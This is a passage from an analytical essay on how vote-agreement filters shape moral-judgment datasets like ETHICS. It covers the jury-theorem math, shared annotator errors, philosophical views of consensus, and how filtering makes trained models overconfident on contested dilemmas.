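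The proof requires a common panel only for claims that could clash with one another, so unrelated groups of items can go to different annotators. A common panel doesn't add work, since three claims that can't all be true take 15 judgments whether five people judge all three or 15 people judge one each. Under a four-of-five rule, the common panel rules out accepting all three, while separate panels can accept all three up to 10% of the time. The difficult part is identifying which items are connected before assigning them.

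## Whether high agreement shows that a label is right

A dataset can be free of contradictions and still be wrong. Suppose five annotators all think that lying is never acceptable, even to save a life. They will all condemn every lie in the dataset, so their labels will be consistent and pass any agreement threshold, even if the annotators are mistaken. List distinguishes coherence, or whether accepted claims fit together, from correspondence, or whether they are true, and a guarantee of consistency ensures only coherence.

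The main argument that agreement is evidence of truth comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, which Pettit used in the traffic light case.

### How much a vote is worth

Under the theorem's assumptions, annotators judge independently and have the same competence, *p*, which is their chance of being right and is greater than one half. Suppose *p* is also the same for wrong acts and acceptable ones.

Suppose *h* annotators say "wrong" and *k* say "not wrong". If the act was wrong, the probability of these particular votes is *p*^*h* × (1 − *p*)^*k*. If it was not, the probability is (1 − *p*)^*h* × *p*^*k*. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which the votes should change the odds that the act was wrong:

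odds after the vote = odds before the vote × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(*h* − *k*).

With a competence of 0.7, each vote for "wrong" multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each vote for "not wrong" divides them by 7/3. If the odds start even and four of five annotators say "wrong", the one opposing vote cancels one of the four, leaving three. The odds become (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, which is a 93% chance that the label is right.

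Only the margin, *h* − *k*, appears in the formula. If 52 of 101 annotators say "wrong", the margin is again three and the chance is 93%, although the majority is only about 51%. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, traces this result to Condorcet and generalises it to cases where the two verdicts aren't equally likely beforehand. In his example, a jury that votes 507 to 493 is more likely to be right than one that votes 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 rather than 12.

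| Votes | Share | Margin | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 1 | 70% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 3 | 93% |
| 52 of 101 | 51% | 3 | 93% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 5 | 98.6% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 6 | 99.4% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 20 | over 99.99% |

Trusting a vote of 52 to 49 as much as a vote of 4 to 1 may seem absurd, partly because the model makes such a close vote very unlikely. If each of 101 annotators has a 70% chance of being right, about 71 of them should agree. A vote of 52 to 49 would therefore be a good reason to doubt the model.

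### What follows for percentage cutoffs

On a panel of five, the model supports filtering. A 3-to-2 majority is no more reliable than a single annotator, so these labels are the least trustworthy. With a competence of 0.7, the majority label is right on 84% of all items. A four-of-five rule deletes 44% of the items, and the labels that remain are right 94.5% of the time. Filtering is therefore worthwhile if new items are easy to write.

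On a panel as large as 100 annotators, the majority would be wrong on fewer than one item in 10,000, so a cutoff has almost no errors to remove. An 80% cutoff would still delete more than 98% of the items, because typically only about 70 annotators agree. List proves that if the required share is higher than the annotators' competence, the chance that a correct label passes shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. If the rule instead requires a fixed margin of votes, that chance rises towards certainty.

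A builder who wants labels to be right with probability *c*, and thinks a share *r* of the acts are wrong, should therefore accept the label "wrong" when the margin is at least

log[*c*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *c*))] / log[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

For 99% confidence with even starting odds and a competence of 0.7, the margin must be at least six votes, so even a unanimous panel of five is too small. With a competence of 0.6, the margin must be at least twelve. The builder could keep asking new annotators until one answer leads by the required margin, which would take few votes on easy items and many on hard ones.

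The chance that a label is right also depends on the starting odds. Even odds are reasonable for the short scenarios in ETHICS, since each writer supplied one act that was clearly wrong and one that was not. In a collection where only a tenth of the acts are wrong, a vote of 4 to 1 for "wrong" gives odds of 1.4 to 1, or a 59% chance, that the act is wrong.

### When one verdict is easier to get right

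The vote margin alone doesn't show how likely a label is to be right if annotators recognise acceptable acts more reliably than wrong ones. The ETHICS instructions could have this effect, because they ask whether an act is *clearly* wrong. Suppose annotators say "wrong" about 60% of wrong acts and "not wrong" about 90% of acceptable ones. If wrong and acceptable acts are equally common, a vote of 4 to 1 for "wrong" is right 99.8% of the time, but a vote of 4 to 1 for "not wrong" is right only 81% of the time. If 52 of 101 annotators say "not wrong", the act was almost certainly wrong, because about 91 of them would have said "not wrong" about an acceptable one.

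List shows that in such cases neither a fixed margin nor a fixed percentage gives the same confidence across panel sizes, so his result doesn't make percentages irrelevant in general. A builder has to know something about the annotators' mistakes before choosing either cutoff.

Competence can also fall below one half. As List points out, someone who has a 70% chance of recognising each of two truths, independently, has only a 49% chance of recognising both. The right verdict on a lie may depend on both a moral rule and what the lie prevented. If most people miss at least one of these, a larger panel is more likely to agree on the wrong answer.

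### Mistakes that everyone makes

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. Annotators read the same text, and many share a country, a language and an upbringing. If a phrase misleads everyone who reads it, asking more people doesn't help. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, call the jury theorem inapplicable in its current form.

A filter based only on agreement can't remove mistakes that all the annotators share, and it makes them a larger share of the dataset. Suppose a misleading phrase leads all five annotators to the wrong label on 5% of items, while on the rest each annotator independently has a 0.7 probability of being right. The misleading items all pass the four-of-five rule, but only 56% of the others do, so the misleading items make up 8.6% of what remains. Filtering still improves the labels overall, from 80% right to 86%,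 but by less than it would if all mistakes were independent.

Unanimity can even be a warning sign. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) imagine a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. The test is right 70% of the time, but 1% of pots contain an additive that makes the test indicate Britain 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. Confidence that the pot is British rises with the first few results for Britain, peaks at about 95% after five in a row, and then falls towards 50%, because a long unbroken run is more likely to come from a pot with the additive.

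The same numbers can apply to annotators who are normally right 70% of the time, if 1% of scenarios have wording that makes 90% of readers say "wrong" whether or not the act was wrong. If all twenty annotators say "wrong", there is only a 62% chance that the act was wrong, compared with 99.8% if fourteen of them do. Annotators who are right 70% of the time would be expected to split about fourteen to six, so a unanimous vote suggests that the wording swayed them.

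Gunn and colleagues find a similar pattern in police line-ups. They assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, and that one line-up in a hundred is biased against the suspect. Under these assumptions, the chance of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. They also cite an ancient Jewish rule under which a court acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all the judges voted to convict. They conclude that where hidden failures like these are possible, a decision rule needs an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one.

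For moral datasets, an upper limit on agreement would usually be a mistake, because unanimity is suspicious only on items that should have divided people. The paradox depends on a competence of 0.7, and people are surely better than that at recognising that stealing from a friend is wrong. With a competence of 0.98, twenty unanimous votes are right 99.8% of the time even if one scenario in a hundred is misleading.

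### Two checks on the ETHICS labels

One way to look for shared mistakes is to ask people who are less likely to share them. Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking workers in India relabel each short commonsense scenario in the test set. The majority answer, with ties broken at random, matched the original label 93.9% of the time.

In the main text, they take the figure to suggest that cultures disagree somewhat about the right answers, but in an appendix they suspect that many of the mismatches come from idioms and other misunderstandings. The figure alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because a misunderstanding can produce the same votes as a real difference in moral views. Suppose a scenario says "I roasted my brother at his wedding". Readers who know that this means teasing him in a speech will probably see nothing wrong, but a panel unfamiliar with the phrase could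 unanimously condemn the narrator.

Random slips might also contribute to the disagreement, depending on how reliable the workers were. If everyone in both groups was independently right 90% of the time, the two panels would disagree on fewer than one item in 500, far below the 6.1% observed. If everyone was right 76% of the time, slips alone would produce disagreement on about 6% of items. Asking the Indian workers to explain their answers on the mismatched items would have been more informative than the percentage.

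The other check came from Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), two researchers trained as academic philosophers. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, they relabelled 100 random examples from each of the deontology, utilitarianism and virtue parts. They disagreed with the published label on 19% of the utilitarian pairs. They also judged that 17% of the utilitarian examples and 8% of the deontology examples needed more context, and that 18% of the deontology examples tested only whether something was physically possible.

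The 19% disagreement rate is weaker evidence against high-agreement filtering than it seems. The utilitarian part of ETHICS had the dataset's weakest filter, which let a comparison pass by four votes to three. The task was to judge how pleasant a situation would be for a typical American, which philosophical training doesn't obviously help with. The sample was also only 100, so the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%.

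Missing context is more troubling because annotators can agree about an incomplete story by all filling the gap with the same assumption. A vote count doesn't show whether they agree about that assumption or about what the story says.

### The same verdict for different reasons

People can also agree on a verdict while disagreeing about why it is right. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, two annotators who judged the same item gave the same answer 88% of the time, but the principles they chose to explain it overlapped much less.

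The researchers measured the overlap between two annotators by dividing the number of principles that both chose by the number that either chose. If one annotator picks harm and honesty and another picks harm and respect, they share one principle out of three, an overlap of 0.33. The average overlap was 0.42 in the commonsense part and 0.27 in the deontology part.

The same thing happened with language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority label on 88% to 89% of items, about as often as two humans matched each other. But the overlap between the principles chosen by annotators and by all seven models Machidon and colleagues tested was only 0.35 in the commonsense part and 0.24 in the deontology part.

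In one deontology item, someone is asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." The item's three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Similarly, across all the deontology items, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38%, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

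Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreement on labels is not enough to show that a model shares human values. Their figures support this, but the difference between models and people is modest compared with the differences among the people. Low overlap does not always mean conflict, since a lie can be both harmful and disrespectful, and one annotator may mention the harm while another mentions the disrespect. The annotators were also few and shared a broadly Central European background.

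A unanimous label can have little support if the judges reach it for different reasons. Suppose three judges agree that an act is wrong only if it breaks a promise, causes harm or shows disrespect. They all condemn a certain lie, but each for a different one of these reasons, and each rejects the other two. Each reason then has the support of only one judge. If a later lie breaks a promise but causes no harm and shows no disrespect, only one of them will condemn it.

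### Why some philosophers rely on consensus

The idea that agreement is a mark of reliable moral judgment is much older than crowdsourcing. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick sets four conditions for being as certain as possible of a claim that seems self-evident. Its terms must be clear, it must survive careful reflection, it must be consistent with other such claims, and people must not disagree about it.

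Sidgwick defends the last condition by arguing that truth is the same for every mind, so if two people contradict each other, at least one is mistaken. If you have no more reason to suspect the other person of error than yourself, thinking about the disagreement should leave you neutral, at least for a time.

This is a good argument for not trusting labels on divided items. It gives less support to the labels that remain, because Sidgwick treats the absence of disagreement as necessary for certainty, not as proof. He also observes that common moral maxims get almost universal assent only while they are vague. Nearly everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, but people agree less about whether a promise still binds when circumstances have changed. A high threshold applied to general principles may therefore select the vague ones.

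John Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, gives agreement a more limited role. He looks for moral principles that fit the "considered judgments" of competent people, meaning those who are reasonably intelligent, informed, open-minded and able to imagine other people's interests. One requirement is that competent judges reach the same verdict on similar cases at different times and places. If a third decide one way, a third the other way and a third don't know, none of their verdicts counts. Rawls thinks it unreasonable to be confident in a judgment that competent people dispute.

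A high-agreement filter resembles Rawls's requirement that judges agree, but it leaves out most of his other requirements. Rawls also requires judges to inquire carefully into the facts, hear from everyone concerned, feel certain of their verdict and have nothing to gain from it. He excludes hypothetical cases, while many scenarios in moral datasets are invented.

Rawls prefers to start with familiar cases that are not especially difficult, which supports starting with the kind of item that passes a filter. But he wants the resulting principles to settle harder cases too, in a way that nearly all competent judges can accept after discussion. He also allows a principle to overturn a considered judgment if the judgment seems mistaken on reflection. A filtered dataset contains few hard cases to test a principle on, and its labels stay fixed even when a principle conflicts with them.

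### Agreement that later generations rejected

According to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and White people in 1958, compared with 94% in 2021. If everyone who did not approve in 1958 would have labelled such a marriage "wrong", a four-of-five filter would have kept that label for 98.5% of random five-person panels. In 2021, it would have kept the opposite label for 97% of panels.

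Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that most societies have been guilty of serious wrongdoing without knowing it, so ours probably is too. Williams gives the example of the Romans, who thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet kept slaves and crucified people.

A defender of consensus can reply that these were not the considered judgments of impartial people. Slave owners profited from slavery, and nobody gave enslaved people an equal say. On this view, past errors discredit only agreement among people who share an interest or a prejudice. Most people in the past also agreed that it is wrong to betray a friend or rob a neighbour, and we still think so.

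This reply is convincing for much of what ETHICS contains, but it doesn't help a builder identify which of today's agreements rest on a shared interest or prejudice. Nearly any panel would label "I had a hamburger for lunch" as not wrong, although some philosophers argue that eating meat is a serious wrong. If they are right, the panel's unanimity comes from a shared habit, and adding annotators from the same society would only make the mistaken label look more reliable.

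### Whether every item has one right answer

All the calculations about competence assume that each item has exactly one right answer. If items have no single right answer, neither an annotator's 70% accuracy nor the formula for the odds has any meaning. A builder who discards minority votes as errors makes the same assumption, often without stating it.

The assumption is plausible when the minority has misread the scenario. But philosophers dispute whether anyone is mistaken when annotators understand the scenario in the same way and weigh honesty against kindness differently. Sidgwick would say that someone is. A relativist, who thinks moral claims are true only relative to a standard, could say that each annotator is right by their own standard.

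Asking people the same question repeatedly gives some evidence about why they disagree. If people split 60 to 40 only because of random slips, each person should depart from their own usual answer about 40% of the time. In the kidney experiments, Boerstler and colleagues found that people did so only 10% to 18% of the time on controversial questions. Disagreement on such questions therefore probably reflects stable differences between people more than carelessness. One side could still be wrong, but its members would then be wrong consistently, and asking more people like them would not correct the label.

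Percentages matter again if the aim is to record what people think. List notes that a required share can be justified on grounds other than truth, such as protecting minorities or showing that a decision has broad support. He adds that these may be good reasons where it is unclear whether there is a fact to discover. The title of the ETHICS paper refers to "shared human values", and how widely people share a value is a question about percentages. A soft label, which records the vote shares, shows this more directly than a single verdict does.

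A small panel gives only a rough estimate of how much of the population agrees with a label. If four of five randomly chosen people agree with it, the share of the population that does could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

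## Which cases disappear and how the remaining data lean

Dataset builders use agreement filters to remove items that divide people, but a filter uses only the votes of one panel. Five annotators may happen to agree about an act that divides the country, or split over one that almost nobody disputes. So an item survives the filter with some probability, which depends on its vote share in the population the annotators come from.

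### An item's chance of surviving

Let *q* be the share of the population that would call an act wrong, and suppose five randomly chosen annotators each answer "wrong" or "not wrong". If researchers keep an item when at least four agree in either direction, they discard it only when the panel splits three to two. There are ten ways to pick the two annotators who are outvoted. The chance of a three-to-two vote for "wrong" is therefore 10*q*³(1 − *q*)², and the chance of a three-to-two vote for "not wrong" is 10*q*²(1 − *q*)³. Subtracting both from 1 gives

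chance of being kept = 1 − 10*q*²(1 − *q*)².

| Split in the population | Kept by four of five | Share of those with the minority's label | Kept by 95 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 37.5% | no majority | almost never |
| 60–40 | 42% | 21% | almost never |
| 70–30 | 56% | 6% | almost never |
| 80–20 | 74% | 0.9% | almost never |
| 90–10 | 92% | 0.05% | 6% |
| 95–5 | 98% | less than 0.01% | 62% |

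An item on which people are evenly split passes the filter 37.5% of the time, and its label is then equally likely to be "wrong" or "not wrong", depending on which five people the researchers happened to ask. Nothing in the published dataset distinguishes it from an item that nearly everyone would judge the same way.

Suppose a dataset has 100 items. Sixty are clear, with 95% of the population on one side, and 40 are evenly split.

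| Rule | Clear items kept | Contested items kept | Contested share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Four of five | about 59 | 15 | 20% |
| Five of five | about 46 | 2 or 3 | 5% |
| 80 of 100 | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| 95 of 100 | about 37 | 0 | 0% |

The four-of-five rule halves the share of contested items. About 15 of the 74 surviving items still have coin-flip labels, so a model that predicted the majority view on every clear item would match only about 90% of the labels on average. The rule requiring 95 of 100 votes removes every contested item, but it also removes 23 clear ones, because a panel of 100 often falls just short of 95 votes when the true share is 95%. An 80% cutoff on 100 votes separates the two kinds almost perfectly, but it takes twenty times as many judgments as a panel of five.

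A later step in building ETHICS may have concentrated the arbitrary labels. Hendrycks and colleagues trained two small language models on part of the data, then made a "Hard Test" set from the remaining examples on which those models did worst. They wanted to exclude examples that a model can solve from superficial cues. But models also do badly on examples with arbitrary labels, so the Hard Test set would tend to collect those too. The researchers describe an extra round of consensus cleaning for the normal test set, but not for the hard one. Few examples may be affected, since the writers were already avoiding divisive topics.

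The pool of 60 and 40 is invented, and real items are contested for different reasons. A filter can remove most of a topic, or the cases where one duty conflicts with another. It can also keep an item but hide the views of people who disagree with its label.

### Whole topics

Some topics divide people so much that a strict filter would leave almost nothing. In May 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether each of 20 behaviours was morally acceptable or morally wrong. Its *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports at most 89% agreement on any of them, so none would meet a 95% cutoff. Among the behaviours that most people accept, only birth control, at 83%, would meet an 80% cutoff, while divorce, at 74%, would miss it.

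Views on abortion were almost evenly split, with 49% calling it acceptable and 41% calling it wrong. If we leave out everyone else, a random panel of five would keep an item on abortion about 38% of the time, and more than a third of the labels kept would be "wrong".

These figures overstate the loss in one respect. Poll questions are about abortion in general, whereas a dataset item describes a particular case, which may be much clearer. Nearly everyone would condemn a man who secretly gave his girlfriend drugs to end her pregnancy. A filter would keep that item, and the dataset would then cover abortion only through cases that both sides of the debate judge alike.

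*Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) cites an earlier study that sorted personal stories from the Reddit forum used by ETHICS and Scruples into family, friendships, work, romantic relationships and society. The posts about society, which concerned politics, racism or gender, were the most controversial. Filtering for agreement would therefore also leave this kind of collection with a larger share of stories about private life, even if nobody set out to exclude politics.

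Which topics disappear also depends on where the annotators live. Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) covers 25 countries. India (65%) and Nigeria (55%) are the only two where most adults say divorce is morally wrong. A majority calls gambling wrong in ten countries, while in ten others a majority considers it acceptable or not a moral issue. In Indonesia, 89% of adults call gambling wrong, so panels of five Indonesians would keep an item on it about 90% of the time, nearly always with the label "wrong". About two thirds of Australians have no moral objection to gambling, so Australian panels would keep the item about half the time, usually as "not wrong".

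### Conflicts between duties

People may agree that you should protect children and be loyal to your friends, yet disagree about what to do when you can't do both. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) characterise everyday dilemmas by such conflicts, between values and between obligations to other people. They used machine learning to classify 369,161 posts from the same Reddit forum. In 44% of them, someone had done or wanted to do something that another person in the relationship disapproved of, and in 24% someone had failed to do what the other person wanted or expected. A representative US sample of 510 people described broadly similar problems.

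These dilemmas are common, but not all of them are divisive. When the poster had failed to do what someone close to them expected, an average of 24% of verdicts went against the poster. Many such stories could pass a high-agreement filter, mostly with verdicts in the poster's favour.

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) provides better evidence of disagreement. It adapted and reannotated 100 dilemmas from DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday quandaries, to study whether models treat demographic groups fairly. In one, a teacher sees a colleague who is a close friend bullying students, and can stay silent or report it. Three annotators chose an option for each dilemma, first from the description alone and then after reading what would go wrong under each option. They also recorded which option was better for the person described, here the bullying friend, regardless of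 which was morally right.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The table also gives the share of dilemmas on which all three annotators agreed. This share can be calculated from the published agreement between pairs, because a unanimous panel contains three agreeing pairs and a two-to-one panel contains one.

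| Question | Fleiss' kappa | Average agreement between two annotators | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do, from the description alone | 0.32 | 66% | 49% |
| What to do, after reading the consequences | 0.36 | 68% | 52% |
| Which option is better for the person described | 0.92 | 96% | 94% |

Requiring all three annotators to agree, as ETHICS does for character traits, would delete about half of these dilemmas. For comparison, when Machidon and colleagues reannotated 500 ETHICS items, kappa was 0.755, and their figures imply that all three annotators agreed on roughly 82% of them.

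The annotators probably disagreed over DailyDilemmas mainly because they weighed the considerations differently. Careless reading can't explain much of the disagreement, because the same annotators almost always agreed about who would benefit. Uncertainty about what would happen wasn't the main cause either, since describing the consequences barely increased agreement. However, three annotators and 100 dilemmas are a small basis for generalising, and Shafiei and colleagues didn't select the dilemmas to be representative of daily life.

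The deontology part of ETHICS contains conflicts between duties, in the form of requests and excuses. For example, if someone asks you to walk a dog, the dog being sick is a good excuse. Annotators agree about such cases because one consideration easily outweighs the other. A high-agreement filter keeps these cases and discards the close ones, so the remaining data contain many cases where a strong excuse overrides a duty and few that people find hard to weigh.

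### People who are usually outvoted

The filter can keep an item but lose a minority's view of it. Suppose 10% of a population belongs to a religious group whose members all think a certain practice is wrong, and everyone else thinks it is fine. If at least four of five randomly chosen annotators must agree, the item passes the filter 92% of the time, and the group's verdict becomes the label in only about one in 2,000 of those cases. Majority voting without a filter would also nearly always overrule the group, but the filter makes the result look like consensus because every surviving label has at least 80% support on its panel.

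This matters more if the same people are outvoted each time. Everyone's views still shape most of the labels when a different tenth of the population dissents on each item, but if the same tenth dissents on every item about family life, the dataset contains almost no information about how they think families should behave.

Recruitment can make this worse, because a dissenting group that isn't on the panel can't lower the measured agreement. *NLPositionality* (2023) asked 612 people to judge 300 items from *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a large collection of judgments about social norms, and compared their answers with the original labels. The labels corresponded most closely to the views of people who were white, college-educated, aged 20 to 30 and from English-speaking countries, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.76.

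Diversifying a panel without changing the threshold doesn't preserve dissent, because the filter often discards items on which groups disagree. In the Gallup poll, Democrats were 55 percentage points more likely than Republicans to find abortion acceptable. A gap of that size could mean, for example, that 80% of one group and 25% of the other accept some practice. With panels drawn only from the first group, the filter would keep the item as "acceptable" 74% of the time. With panels drawn only from the second, it would keep the item as "wrong" 63% of the time. With panels drawn equally from both, it would discard the item 62% of the time.

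Overruling dissenters would matter less if they were less sure of their verdicts than the majority. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) found partial support for this in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 Reddit dilemmas and used a language model to classify whether each comment sounded certain. When the minority was smaller than about 30%, the majority was usually more certain. As the split approached 50–50, either side could be more certain. So when a small panel labels a near-even item almost at random, the side it overrules may be just as convinced as the side it favors.

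Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that casts some doubt on Reddit vote counts. They asked 2,159 people to judge two dilemmas each and then judge them again. People who had seen how Reddit users voted changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of judgments, compared with 5.3% for people who had not. The more Reddit users disagreed with a participant, the more likely the participant was to waver. Reddit readers can see other people's comments before voting, so some stories may reach 95% agreement partly because dissenters give way or keep quiet.

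### The case for starting with clear cases

Building a dataset of clear cases can still be reasonable. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defended the approach in the Alignment Newsletter when ETHICS appeared in 2020. He usually expected papers on AI ethics to be about something controversial, such as trolley problems or autonomous weapons, and was pleased to see one about principles that most people accept. It seemed far more important to him that AI systems understand basics like "unprovoked violence is typically bad" before anyone turns to disputed questions.

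This is a good argument. A model that fails to classify pushing an old man out of his wheelchair as wrong has a more urgent problem than its answers about assisted suicide. Clear cases are also a fairer test, because when a model gives the "wrong" answer on an evenly split item, the error may be in the label. Forcing a one-word verdict on a question that divides thoughtful people would make the dataset look more complete without adding information. Shah observed in the same issue of the newsletter that human values don't settle what to do in every situation.

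A declared limit also differs from a hidden bias. People don't call a spelling test biased for leaving out words with two accepted spellings. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their examples are not ambiguous dilemmas, describe the thresholds they used, and name the three countries their annotators came from, so a reader of the paper knows roughly what is missing.

### Where the defence fails

People who reuse a dataset often overlook its limits. In their summary of earlier work, Shafiei and colleagues list ETHICS among "dilemma corpora", although its builders said it was not one. They cite it only in passing, and none of their results depend on it. But a reader who knew ETHICS only from that sentence would take a high score on it as evidence that a model handles dilemmas well.

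A model's score on filtered data can be much higher than the share of all cases it handles well. In the earlier pool of 60 clear and 40 contested items, a model might judge 98% of the clear items correctly but give a confident, one-sided verdict on every contested one, without mentioning that people disagree. It would score about 98% on the data left by the strict filter, which contain no contested items. If handling a contested case well means recognising that it is contested, the model would handle only 59 of the original 100 items well. Its score accurately measures performance on clear cases but is badly misleading as a measure of moral competence.

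Machidon and colleagues considered many of the original ETHICS items too shallow for studying moral reasons, so even on clear cases, a high score may not show that a model weighed moral considerations.

The defence also assumes that the filter worked as its builders intended. With panels of five, some contested items get through with arbitrary labels, so the claim that the examples are unambiguous is wrong about those items. Nobody knows how many such items ETHICS contains, because the researchers didn't keep the raw votes. The claim also doesn't specify who finds the items clear. An item on which one group is always outvoted can look as clear as one on which everybody agrees.

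Finally, Shah's argument supports teaching and testing the basics before the controversial parts, but it gives no reason to stop at the basics. A developer who tests a model only on clear cases has checked only the first stage, and people will often bring a moral question to a chatbot because the answer isn't clear to them.

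## What models learn from filtered labels

A model will usually answer a contested question even if that question was filtered out of its training data. Deleting the question doesn't teach the model to abstain from similar cases, so its answers to them depend on patterns it learned from other items.

### How clear cases shape answers to contested ones

A simple moral classifier assigns probabilities to two answers and has no third answer for "people disagree about this". Hendrycks and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they trained a language model, RoBERTa-large, on the utilitarian part of ETHICS to score how pleasant a situation would be. The model had to output a score for any input, so it gave the meaningless string "jdkfjlsd" a score of −1.8. It also ranked the choices in a trolley problem, the kind of dilemma that ETHICS was designed to leave out. Pulling a lever so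 that a train hits one person instead of three scored −4.6, and leaving the lever alone scored −7.9.

Training on clear cases can leave a model's answers on contested cases almost entirely open. Suppose a training set contains only cruel lies, labelled "wrong", and kind truths, labelled "not wrong". Score dishonesty as +1 and honesty as −1, and cruelty as +1 and kindness as −1. A model multiplies the honesty score by a weight *a* and the kindness score by a weight *b*, adds the results, and labels the act wrong if the total is positive. A cruel lie scores *a* + *b* and a kind truth scores −(*a* + *b*), so any positive weights fit every label. But a kind lie scores *a* − *b*, so its label depends on which weight is larger, and the training data don't determine that. Two models with perfect scores on the clear cases can therefore give opposite verdicts on the kind lie, both with high confidence.

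For a similar reason, a consistent training set doesn't guarantee consistent output. The theorem about thresholds covers only the claims that people voted on. A model also gives verdicts on new claims, and ordinary training doesn't force those verdicts to be consistent with one another. A model trained on consistent labels could still classify as true both the rule that a lie preventing no serious harm is wrong and the claim that some new lie prevented none, yet label that lie "not wrong".

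Models trained on the filtered ETHICS labels made even simpler mistakes. BERT-base gave a 55% probability that advising Lauren to get sterilised to improve the gene pool was clearly wrong. When Hendrycks and colleagues changed the name to Ruth, the probability fell to 46%, so the model no longer classified the advice as clearly wrong. The pleasantness model scored winning $100,000 slightly above winning $101,000.

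A filter can also distort a model's confidence about the contested items that pass it. Standard training penalises a classifier more when it gives less probability to the recorded label. Across a group of items that the model can't tell apart, the average penalty is lowest when the probability it predicts for each label equals the share of those items with that label. The table shows what an ideal learner would predict for a group of similar acts if random annotators labelled them in different ways.

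| People who would say "wrong" | One annotator per item | Majority of five | Four of five, rest discarded | Five of five, rest discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 79% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 94% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |

With a four-of-five filter, acts that 70% of people would condemn appear in the training data as acts that 94% would condemn. Majority voting alone causes a good part of this exaggeration, so keeping every item but recording only the winning verdict would not remove it. With a panel of 100 and a 95% cutoff, hardly any contested items pass the filter, so the model's confidence about them depends on how it generalizes from the clear ones.

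### Early tests of whether models notice disagreement

Hendrycks and colleagues thought that a system should detect when people may substantially disagree, so they tested whether their models were less certain about the roughly 1,000 Reddit stories with nearly even votes than about clear-cut stories. They measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen divided story gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear-cut one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

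BERT-large scored 58%, RoBERTa-large 69% and ALBERT-xxlarge 56% at detecting when there was hardly a majority. They were much better at giving the majority's verdict, classifying between 85% and 90% of the ordinary commonsense test items correctly. The detection test was also easier than real use would be, because it left out every story with a majority between 60% and 95%. On the other hand, the researchers relied on the models' existing uncertainty and did not train them to detect disagreement. These are small models from before 2021, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

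Three years later, Scherrer and colleagues gave the MoralChoice scenarios to 28 language models. They worded each scenario six ways and sampled five answers per wording for the clear scenarios and ten for the ambiguous ones. Most models strongly favoured the commonsense action in the clear scenarios, and most were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, as one would hope.

Seven models, including GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, were more decisive. Their answers to an ambiguous scenario typically split about 80 to 20. For example, when a terminally ill mother asks for help to die, the answers from GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 all clearly favored refusing. Some of this decisiveness may come from the test, since the researchers told the models not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions.

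Scherrer and colleagues suspect that companies trained the decisive models on human preferences, and that the models extended what they learned to ambiguous cases. That would fit the mechanism described above, but they did not test it. The decisive models were also among the largest in their families, so size could be part of the explanation. One of the seven, Google's Flan-T5-XL, learned from academic datasets rather than human preferences.

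### Newer models and the spread of human answers

A model's uncertainty may not match how much people disagree, so more recent studies have compared models' answers with actual vote shares. Russo and colleagues used 1,618 Reddit dilemmas with an average of 32 human judgments each. They asked each of ten models about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. If 50% of the human judgments and 84% of the model's answers are "acceptable", the gap is 0.34.

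That was the average gap for GPT models on the most evenly divided dilemmas. Across all dilemmas, it was 0.25 for GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models. Mixing the answers of several models reduced the gap only to 0.22, and telling the models to answer as people of various ages and genders did not help. On divided dilemmas, even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

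Models match people best when people agree, partly because of how the gap between them is calculated. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of only 0.05 when 95% of people agree, but 0.45 when 55% do. The GPT models' gap of 0.34 is a little smaller than 0.45, but their answers are still far from matching the human spread. Someone who asked one of these models about a divided dilemma would usually hear just one side.

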